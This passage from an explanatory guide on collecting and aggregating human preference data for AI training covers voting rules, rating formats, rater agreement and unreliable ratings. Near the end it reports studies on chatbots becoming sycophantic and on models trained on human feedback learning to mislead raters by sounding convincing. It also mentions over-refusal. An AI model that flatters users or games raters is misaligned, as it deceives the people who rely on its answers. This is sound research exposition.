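Averaging would give the right answer if people could report their gains and losses on a common scale. But they use a slider, and one person may mark as five points a difference that another would mark as fifty. If the 60% rate A five points higher than B and the 40% rate it only six points lower, the average favours A by 0.6 points, even though the harm to the 40% is much larger than the gain to the 60%. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider for PRISM because it can record strength of feeling, but they acknowledge that its scores are harder to compare between people.

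Alignment training usually pools all the comparisons and fits one reward model to them, as if they came from a single, slightly inconsistent person. The Bradley–Terry model, the formula for noisy choice in the previous section, turns a 60% win rate for A into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour. Training then makes A more likely. Unless the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this, the trained model ends up giving A to nearly everyone, including the 40% it hurts.

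Processing the votes more cleverly would not solve this. If the 40% lost only 0.1 units each, the votes would be the same, but the mean effect of A would be 0.6 − 0.04 = +0.56, and A would deserve to win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this point. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is. With hidden context, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which reply is best on average.

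Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are government aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that hidden context does not always cause harm. If it affects every reply in the same random way, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when one reply matters far more to some people than to others.

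### What kind of vote this is

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, this kind of training follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. With two replies this is the same as a majority vote, but with three it can give a different winner.

Suppose raters rank three replies to the woman with the inattentive boyfriend: a verdict ("leave him"), a balanced reply, and a refusal to comment. For 60% of them, the order from best to worst is verdict, balanced reply, refusal. For the other 40%, it is balanced reply, refusal, verdict.

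| Reply | Against the verdict | Against the balanced reply | Against the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced reply | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The verdict beats each rival head to head, yet the balanced reply gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the links between voting and machine learning, lists this among the known defects of the Borda count. The balanced reply wins only because the refusal is among the options, even if a compromise seems the better outcome here. Without the refusal, the verdict wins 60 to 40. A developer can therefore change, perhaps without noticing, which behaviour training rewards by changing the weak replies in the comparisons.

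Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretend to like the balanced reply least, its average falls to 40%, the refusal's rises to 50%, and the verdict wins with 60%. Crowd workers paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but an organised group rating political answers might try it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average benefit such methods can lose. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get half the average benefit they could have had.

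The result depends on how reliably people choose the reply they value more, which a number called β measures. On a scale where the value of a reply runs from 0 to 1, someone with β = 1 picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 73% of the time. With β = 5 it is over 99%. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

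More reliable choices make the combined result worse because mistakes carry information about how much people care. People who barely care choose almost at random, while people with a lot at stake nearly always choose the same way. In the confrontation example, suppose that people who gain 1 unit from A choose it only 73% of the time, while people who lose 10 almost never do. Then A wins about 0.6 × 73% = 44% of comparisons, and B rightly wins the majority. If everyone chooses without error, a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

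Standard training from human feedback can do worse than this minimum. With no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the distortion can reach at least roughly β, and it is proven not to exceed the square of the expression above, about 6.4 for β = 5. With the usual limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. Its goal is a model that no other permitted model would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons.

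These worst cases use populations designed to make the methods fail, and real losses can be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. Choosing between coffees is a low-stakes test, though, because drinking the wrong one doesn't cause a loss as large as 10 units.

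The same reasoning applies to leaderboards. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of statistical model to its votes, so its top-ranked AI model may not be the one that benefits people most. HUMAINE adjusts for demographic groups and weights them by census data, but its score is still an AI model's expected number of points against all the others, which is close to a Borda count.

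### Alternatives to one score for everyone

In the confrontation example, the mean effect depends on how the developer decides who gets which reply:

| Who gets which reply | Mean effect, compared with B for everyone |
|---|---|
| A for everyone | −3.4 |
| A or B at random, in the ratio 60 to 40 | 0.6 × (−3.4) = −2.04 |
| B for everyone | 0 |
| Each person gets the reply that is better for them | 0.6 × 1 = +0.6 |

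The best outcome requires telling people apart, which a developer can try to do by training for groups. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method for training one model whose replies depend on which groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. In the coffee experiment, the method cut the distortion in the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. But the developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, and the groups have to be relevant to the question. Suppose a developer splits the people in the confrontation example into two equal age groups, and A harms 30% of the younger group and 50% of the older one. The younger group votes for A by 70 to 30, even though its mean effect on them is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. Groups based on past judgements, like Sorensen's, might work better, but new users have no past judgements to group them by.

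Another option is to keep the disagreement in the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that people disagree, or that they judged by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using the low end of each response's range cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The objection is that using the low end gives a few strongly opposed raters something close to a veto, which is less welcome when they simply dislike a topic than when they are pointing out a danger.

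Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, go further and train several reward models, weighted so that if 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, reward models with 60% of the total weight do too. The developer can use each reward model to train a separate version of the chatbot, then show users several replies, let them choose a version, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. This requires no information about who the raters are. But reward models that match public opinion also reproduce its mistakes, and the table shows that choosing at random in proportion to the votes still does harm on average.

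A developer can also decide openly whose votes should count, as in jury selection. For each kind of question, someone specifies who sits on a panel, and a model trained on individual raters predicts how its members would vote. A jury on relationship advice might reserve seats for people who have left a violent partner, or for people in the boyfriend's position. The main objection is that whoever assigns the seats can decide the verdict. In the confrontation example, a jury of 12 that mirrors the population would choose A by 7 to 5, and moving two seats to the people A harms would reverse the result. The developer can at least publish the list of seats so that others can dispute it.

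Personalisation fits the model to each user, and could in principle reach the last row of the table. About 12% of the PRISM participants asked for customisation, and only about 1% rejected it. The main worry is that a model which learns what a user likes will learn to agree with her. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more such agreement, but not in GPT-5.1, which suggests that developers can avoid it. Halpern and colleagues warn of echo chambers, and *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models may bring up sensitive personal details where they don't belong.

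Personalisation also takes into account only the user's preferences. Kirk and colleagues note that what one participant prefers can conflict with other people's interests. A chatbot tuned to the woman's tastes may learn that she likes being told her boyfriend is at fault, and her ratings won't correct it if he isn't.

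## Asking for judgements with comparisons, scales and rubrics

Once a developer has chosen its raters, it has to decide what to ask them. A rater who reads the two replies to the woman with the inattentive boyfriend could be asked to pick one, score each out of seven, or work through a list of criteria. The same raters may favour the flattering reply in one format but not in another.

### What the rater does

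In a paired comparison, the rater reads a prompt and two replies side by side and picks the better one. She doesn't have to decide what a 5 out of 7 means, and she can notice differences too small to change a score. But the result is relative, so a bad reply wins if the other is worse. Paired comparison suits a developer who wants to know which of two versions people favour, or who needs preference pairs for training.

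Some studies also ask how much better the chosen reply is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and could call either one "much better" or "slightly better", or both "about the same". Ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same reply in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to give slight preferences less weight. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five raters put a dollar value on the difference between two replies, and reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing one. Dollar values could stop a majority with mild preferences from outvoting people with a lot at stake, provided that a dollar is worth about the same to each rater.

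With a numerical scale, the rater marks each reply separately. The marks show whether a reply is good enough as well as whether it beats another, so a developer can set a minimum mark. But people use scales differently, as with PRISM's slider, which makes their marks harder to compare. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged paintings on five qualities, both by comparing pairs and by scoring each painting separately, and they agreed more on all five when they compared pairs. A written description of each point on the scale can make raters' marks easier to compare.

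A ranking puts several replies in order. Ranking k replies produces k(k − 1)/2 preference pairs, so the nine outputs that InstructGPT's contractors sometimes ranked gave 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt. Those pairs are not independent, because a rater who misreads one reply can get up to eight of them wrong. Rankings are most useful when the prompt takes a long time to understand and the replies are short. Long replies are slow to rank: in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts took 45 to 50 minutes to award gold, silver and bronze medals to each set of three research reports.

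With a rubric, the rater goes through the criteria one at a time and records which ones the reply meets. This shows the developer what to fix, and it lets a non-specialist apply a standard that a counsellor wrote. However, a rubric can only reveal faults that someone anticipated.

Raters can find unexpected faults by highlighting passages and commenting on them. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had raters mark what they liked and disliked in pairs of long replies, give reasons, and then choose the better reply. On average, raters marked 4.7 passages they disliked in each reply and only 0.5 they liked. The whole task took 455 seconds per pair, only slightly longer than the 419 seconds for a choice alone, probably because most of the effort goes into reading. In the break-up case, a rater might highlight "he is manipulative"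 and write "you've only heard her side". Highlighting is a good choice for long replies of uneven quality, or when a developer doesn't yet know what to put in its rubric.

Finally, the person who held a conversation can judge it as a whole, as HUMAINE's participants did. This can reveal problems that don't show in single replies, such as a chatbot that forgets what the user said earlier or gives in when they press it. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, gave models the requirements for a short story either all at once or over five to nine messages. The average score for meeting the requirements fell from 0.85 to 0.74 when they came gradually, a drop that a single-message test would not have shown.

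Users also know things that an outside reader can't, such as whether a personal remark was welcome. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, models wrote one reply with access to personal details about the user and one without. When the models were told to use these details where appropriate, users preferred the personalised reply in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. Model judges chose the personalised replies much more often than users did. Raters' verdicts on whole conversations are hard to compare because no two conversations are alike, and one overall mark doesn't show where a conversation went wrong.

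### Adding up a rubric

Suppose a rater uses three of the earlier criteria for respecting autonomy to judge a reply to the woman who asked for an opinion. The reply asks about her goals, but it also calls her boyfriend manipulative because he forgot a birthday, and it never gives an opinion.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the user's own goals when weighing the options | +5 | Yes | 5 |
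| Gives an opinion when asked for one, with reasons and limits | +3 | No | 0 |
| Slants or omits information to push one option | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The reply scores 5 − 4 = 1 point out of 8, or 12.5%. The maximum is 8 because a perfect reply earns both positive scores and avoids the penalty. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench uses the same kind of calculation.

Small scoring decisions can change the result a lot. If the woman had not asked for an opinion, the second criterion would not apply, the maximum would fall to 5, and the same reply would score 20%. An evaluator who kept the maximum at 8 would penalise models for withholding opinions that nobody had asked for. Singh and colleagues allow half marks for partly meeting a criterion, so if the rater thought the reply only partly slanted, the penalty would be 2 points and the score would triple to 3 out of 8.

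The weights are value judgements too. In this rubric, a refusal to discuss the boyfriend would score 0, slightly worse than a reply that misrepresents him. Adding up points lets good behaviour compensate for bad, so an evaluator who thinks nothing should excuse slanted information has to make it an automatic fail. Multiplying scores also limits compensation. Singh and colleagues multiply a story's score for meeting the requirements by its score for structure, both from 0 to 1, so a story that meets every requirement but has the lowest mark for structure gets zero.

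Developers can also estimate the weights from people's choices, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does with twelve features of each pair of replies. The resulting model predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a model judge with no rubric. But weights learned this way reflect what users like, including any flattery.

A checklist can also miss the quality of the whole. Singh and colleagues used model judges to compare 180 pairs of stories that met the same share of requirements. The judges still rated stories written from a complete brief 0.24 points higher for structure on a five-point scale. A reply to the woman could also meet every criterion and still be muddled, so a question about the reply overall is worth adding.

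### When the format changes the winner

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports an early test of how much the format matters. Thirteen crowd workers scored single replies from 1 to 7, while another thirteen compared the same replies in 500 pairs and could call them equal. The scores and the choices disagreed for 59% of the pairs. Most of these disagreements were between a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and only 14% of all pairs were outright reversals. Different people also worked in each format, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Still, when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. In one such case, the workers making choices liked a reply for being dense and found its rival dull, while those giving scores marked the dense reply down for ignoring the instructions.

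The format also affected which of two improved chatbots looked better. Both generated 64 replies to each prompt and used a reward model to pick one. One reward model was trained on scores and the other on choices, all supplied by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Human raters then judged the selected replies against those of an older OpenAI model. When raters made choices, the choice-trained version's win rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than the original chatbot's, and the score-trained version's was 5.3 points higher. When they gave scores, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. That difference is too small to mean much, but the choice-trained version no longer had a clear lead. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate its progress.

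More recent work finds that a person's judgements can depend on the question asked. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts ranked some reports overall and also judged their relevance, coverage and citations. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on how well the citations supported the claims. An automatic measure of coverage agreed with experts' judgements of coverage in 58% of 60 pairs, but with their overall preferences in only 25%. Hwang and colleagues recommend overall rankings for comparing systems, and explicit questions for checking any single quality. Every model judge tested in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) was also inconsistent, sometimes scoring one answer higher but choosing the other.

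An evaluator can use such differences by asking two questions about each pair. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked 100 people which of two answers seemed more human and which they preferred, then measured how often the majority answers to the two questions differed. For the break-up replies, the questions might be "Which would you rather receive?" and "Which does more to help her make her own decision?" If most raters choose the flattering reply for the first question and the balanced one for the second, the developer learns that training on preferences would work against autonomy.

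### From wins to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, the formula for noisy choice given earlier, also turns paired comparisons into scores. If chatbot versions A and B have scores rA and rB, A beats B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Suppose A wins 70 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting difference is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between samples of this size, is √(1/70 + 1/30), or about 0.22. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.42 to 1.27. The formula converts these limits to win rates of 60% and 78%. So raters favour A, but the developer can't tell whether they favour it slightly or strongly. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 comparisons. The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten raters making ten choices each provide less information than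 100 raters making one each, because one person's taste affects ten results.

With more than two versions, a computer finds the scores that make the whole set of votes most likely. Differences between scores can be added, so the model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If B beats C 60% of the time, B's lead over C is 0.41. Adding A's lead over B, 0.85, gives A a lead over C of about 1.25 (using unrounded figures), so A should beat C about 78% of the time. Leaderboards therefore don't have to test every pair equally often. The prediction can fail if people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or if C does unusually well on the prompts that A finds hard.

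Only the differences between scores mean anything, since adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A high place on a leaderboard therefore shows only that raters liked a model more than its rivals, not that the model is good. Places near the top can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the leader of Chatbot Arena by removing 2 of 57,477 votes, so first place was in practice a tie. They searched for the votes with the most influence, and removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing.

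Evaluators need a rule for counting ties between replies. If A wins 60 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 20, counting each tie as half a win gives A 70% and a score difference of 0.85. Dropping the ties gives 60 wins out of 80, or 75%, and a difference of 1.10. Chatbot Arena in effect counts a tie as half a win for each side. But a tie may depend more on the question than on the models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed three sets of arena votes in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* and found that 30–40% were ties. Ties were about a third more likely on very easy or highly objective questions, but had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. A developer with many ties should therefore check whether its prompts were too easy before concluding that two versions are equally good.

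According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), datasets of human preferences seldom include an option for indifference. Without one, raters who can't choose between two replies have to guess, or may pick the longer one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that some raters have no real opinion. A form could offer "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't judge" as separate answers. If both replies flatter the woman, a rater could then mark them "equally bad", so the developer would know that neither is good.

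### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often simply because they both give the same answer most of the time. Suppose they read 100 replies and flag those that push the user towards a decision. Each flags 80. They flag 70 in common and both leave another 10 unflagged, so they agree on 80%. If each had flagged 80% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

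κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The low figure here reflects a real problem, because the second rater flagged 10 of the 20 replies that the first rater left unflagged. If each had flagged half the replies and they had agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.6.

Weighted kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5, Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings. Labels such as "moderate" for a given value are only conventions. CH-Wang and colleagues call a kappa of 0.47 on choices between replies moderate, but it would count as weak on a stricter scale described in the medical statistics paper *Evaluating inter-rater reliability in the context of "Sysmex UN2000 detection of protein/creatinine ratio"*.

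When nearly all the answers are the same, kappa can be close to zero even though raters rarely disagree. The experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed on 92.6% of their labels, but because almost every label was "correct", kappa was only 0.067. The paper also reports an adjusted kappa, which for yes/no labels is twice the agreement rate minus 1. It would be 0.6 in the example of the 100 replies. The adjusted figure is fairer to the raters, but it can hide their disagreement on the rare bad cases, which may be the ones that matter.

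Raters may disagree because they are careless, the criterion is vague, the replies are nearly identical or they hold different values, and a low agreement figure alone doesn't show which. Hwang and colleagues report that their experts agreed on only 55% of comparisons, but on 82.9% when ties were treated more leniently, and that agreement rose when the systems differed more in quality. It is useful to compare agreement between raters with each rater's own consistency. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters gave the same answer to a repeated question 82% of the time, so they could not be expected to agree perfectly with one another. Low agreement may mean very little when raters mark passages. The raters hired by CH-Wang and colleagues seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they had not been asked to mark every fault and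 might have accepted one another's comments.

An overall result can still be useful when agreement between raters is low. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better of two replies, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Two raters will then agree only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, barely more than chance, but the majority vote of 101 such raters will be right about 98% of the time. Adding raters can't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as the preference for hedging that InstructGPT's raters may have had.

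### Running the study

The instructions should state whose point of view raters should take and which quality comes first when two conflict, such as when the kinder reply is less accurate. They should not reveal which answer the developer hopes for. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* told its participants to judge by overall preference and did not present personalisation as desirable. Worked examples help raters apply difficult criteria, but raters also learn the developer's view from them.

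A pilot round, in which a few people try the task and explain their answers, shows where the instructions fail. CH-Wang and colleagues began with three raters who commented in their own words on 100 replies. The researchers sorted the comments into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, turned these into checkboxes, and hired four new raters for the main study. Using new raters is sensible because the pilot raters helped shape the categories.

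Replies should appear in random order. If raters pick the left-hand reply 55% of the time when two replies are equally good, a version that always appears on the left will seem better than it is. The form should also hide information that might bias raters. *Too Good to Be Real?* hid vote counts, dates and authors' names, and Singh and colleagues hid the model's identity and other raters' marks.

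The pilot also shows how long each item takes, and so how much to pay. CH-Wang and colleagues measured 419 seconds per choice, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid $14 an hour. At those rates, 400 choices take about 47 hours and cost about $650. Experts cost far more. Hwang and colleagues paid them an average of $31 an hour, so ranking one set of three reports cost about $25. Adding questions about each criterion raised the time to 90 minutes and the cost to about $46. A flat fee per item is simpler, but it rewards skimming.

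Raters also need protection from disturbing content. Ziems and colleagues warn that safety and moderation work often involves sustained exposure to it, which can affect workers' mental health. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters' psychological state may affect the preferences they record, in which case working conditions would affect data quality too. This is still a hypothesis, and raters need protection whether or not it is true.

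A test of relationship advice has to include conversations about violence and threats of suicide. The developer should warn raters before they sign up, limit how many such conversations they read in a session, offer them support, and let them skip any item without losing pay. It should also record who skips what, because people who have left a violent partner may be the most likely to skip a conversation about one, and their judgement of the advice is especially valuable. The developer could invite those who skip to help write the rubric, rather than simply replacing them with raters who find the task easier.

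## Checking whether the answers can be trusted

A study with clear instructions and good working conditions can still collect answers that mean little. A rater comparing the two replies to the woman with the inattentive boyfriend may have no settled view and pick one only because the form requires an answer. Another may firmly prefer the flattering reply because she hasn't noticed that it calls the boyfriend manipulative for forgetting a birthday. Asking the same question twice can expose the first rater, whose answer may change, but is much less likely to expose the second, who will probably miss the flaw again.

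### Raters without a settled view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. This makes their answers sensitive to wording. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing.

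*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, mentioned earlier, applies these ideas to ratings of AI models. It distinguishes four kinds of answer. The examples here are cases from PRISM in which one person scored the same reply more than once.

| Kind of answer | What the rater is doing | Example, with one rater's scores out of 100 | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
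| Non-attitude | Answering without having a preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the reply or misunderstanding the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
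| Genuine preference | Reporting a real view, perhaps one that is still forming | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person's scores for an identical reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ones. The classification also depends on their judgement of what people could plausibly have a preference about, which is why they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. But PRISM participants saw up to four replies to an opening message together, so a rater might give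 a greeting 100 beside a faulty reply and 50 beside a warmer one.

About 20% of near-duplicate pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) received scores at least 15 points apart, according to the paper's broader estimate. In more than half of those 136 pairs, the replies were not identical, so a rater could have had good reasons to score them differently.

The team's second dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. None of the prompts appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar ones. They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning, and on these, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to increase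 its power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Averages can hide this instability. Two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app had average scores of 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The change in wording raised some people's scores and lowered others', so the average barely moved. For the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points because one version alarmed people more. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, so those raters may have seen a real difference in danger.

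### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, but their appendix suggests a lower figure. They divided the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five people per prompt from each half and from the whole group. The more consistent half reached a different verdict from the whole group on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and the less consistent half did so on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to combine both comparisons, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Li and colleagues also chose many borderline prompts, on which a small change in the panel can easily reverse a majority.

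The paper's measure of consistency is a more serious problem. It divides the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's scores. A low ratio counts as consistent. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. One rater scores them 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 14 and 800. If random sets of either person's scores have a variance of 800, the ratios are about 0.02 and 1. The second rater's answers look random by this measure, although she may be distinguishing between the prompts more carefully.

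Filtering on such a measure could therefore exclude people whose views depend on the details. It would also raise the average harm rating, because the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. A model trained only on their ratings would probably refuse more requests. Demographic traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter need not exclude any one age group or ethnicity, but it can still exclude a point of view. Li and colleagues treat disagreement about harm as information worth keeping. They found, for example, that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful.

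A developer can also reduce the influence of unstable answers without excluding anyone. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of robots' behaviour in social situations, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for each participant and gives more weight to people who answer consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* filters judgements instead of people, testing models only on pairs where the user had said "much better", because choices of "slightly better" proved unstable. This gives a cleaner test but little information about close calls. Someone may have a useful reason for mixed feelings about the break-up replies, such as "it depends whether she asked for an opinion", which a comment box would record.

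Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that inconsistencies average out when a developer collects enough ratings. They reply that wording may have systematic effects. Their own data give each side some support, since the average moved for the reactor prompts but hardly at all for the app prompts. They also consider the objection that statisticians could build a more detailed model of raters' errors. Such a model would still have to distinguish a rater with no view from one whose view depends on the wording, because the two call for different remedies. It can only do so if someone has repeated and reworded some of the questions.

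Critics could also blame the inconsistencies on careless raters. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and wording of what people rate. This answer is reasonable for the reworded prompts but less convincing for the greeting scores, which could easily come from carelessness. The researchers concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data developers use, or whether filtering and weighting make the trained model better.

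### Four checks on the raters

The paper recommends building checks into the rating task so that a developer can find out how stable the answers are before training on them. This advice does not depend on the paper's 18.6% figure.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same comparison later | A rater picks the balanced reply once and the flattering one the next time | She has no settled view, or finds the replies too close to call |
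| Reword the question without changing its meaning | Her choice changes with the wording | She is forming a view on the spot |
| Swap the order of the replies | She picks the left-hand reply both times | She is choosing by position |
| Compare how groups apply a criterion | Two groups agree on most replies but differ whenever a reply is comforting | They may understand "helpful" differently |

For the first check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that she is less likely to remember her answer. They recommend 15–20 repeats per person. Suppose a rater who guesses between two replies gives the same answer half the time, and a careful rater does so 80% of the time. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 14, about 6% of guessers would pass and about 9% of careful raters would fail. Someone should therefore read a rater's answers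 before excluding her. It also helps to repeat some easy comparisons, where one reply is plainly worse, because a rater who changes her mind only on close calls is probably paying attention.

Repeats are cheap. In a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

Rewording a question takes more skill, because the new version must not add anything. "Does this response assist the user effectively?" is a fair substitute for "Is this response helpful?", but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a second criterion. The developer can show each version to different raters and compare the averages, though this can miss a lot, as the app prompts show. Giving some raters both versions, a few days apart, shows whether individuals change their answers.

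Comparing groups can help detect a problem that the other checks miss. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will give stable answers, but to a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Statisticians test for this by looking for items on which people from different groups respond differently even though their answers are otherwise similar. The test alone can't show whether the groups understand the word differently or want different things from a chatbot. Interviewing 10–20 raters about how they reached their judgements can help settle this. If the word is the problem, the developer should rewrite the criterion. If the groups want different things, rewriting it won't make them agree, and the developer has to decide how to combine their judgements.

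### Faults that raters don't notice

A rater can pass all four checks and still overlook a false statement. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reported an influential early test of this. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, while another group scored the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a model could raise its score by refusing less often, even if it got more facts wrong.

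The researchers then told models to write either confidently or cautiously, and checked a subset of the replies themselves. Crowd workers missed more of the factual errors in confident replies. They also reported more errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not unbiased, but the result suggests that raters used tone as a clue to accuracy. Confidence and overall quality scores were strongly correlated, at 0.68. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because good replies may also sound more confident.

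Length and references can mislead raters too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were more satisfied with detailed answers that contained many references, even when their credibility was questionable, and dense information made it harder for them to notice factual errors. Headings and bullet points may also mislead raters by making a reply look complete. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compared AI models that search the web, irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes about as strongly as citations that supported a claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Raters may also reward agreement, as users did in the experiments with sycophantic chatbots.

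A longer reply may contain more useful advice, so length is not a fault in itself. To separate the effect of length from that of useful advice, a developer could pad some replies without adding information and see whether their scores rise.

Rewarding a model for what raters notice may teach it to sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that models trained on human preferences became more convincing without becoming much more correct. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training setup cut most of the stories the model was asked about so short that it could not have worked out the answers. When they supplied enough of each story and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting they tested. They did not repeat the human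 evaluation.

### Helping raters find the faults

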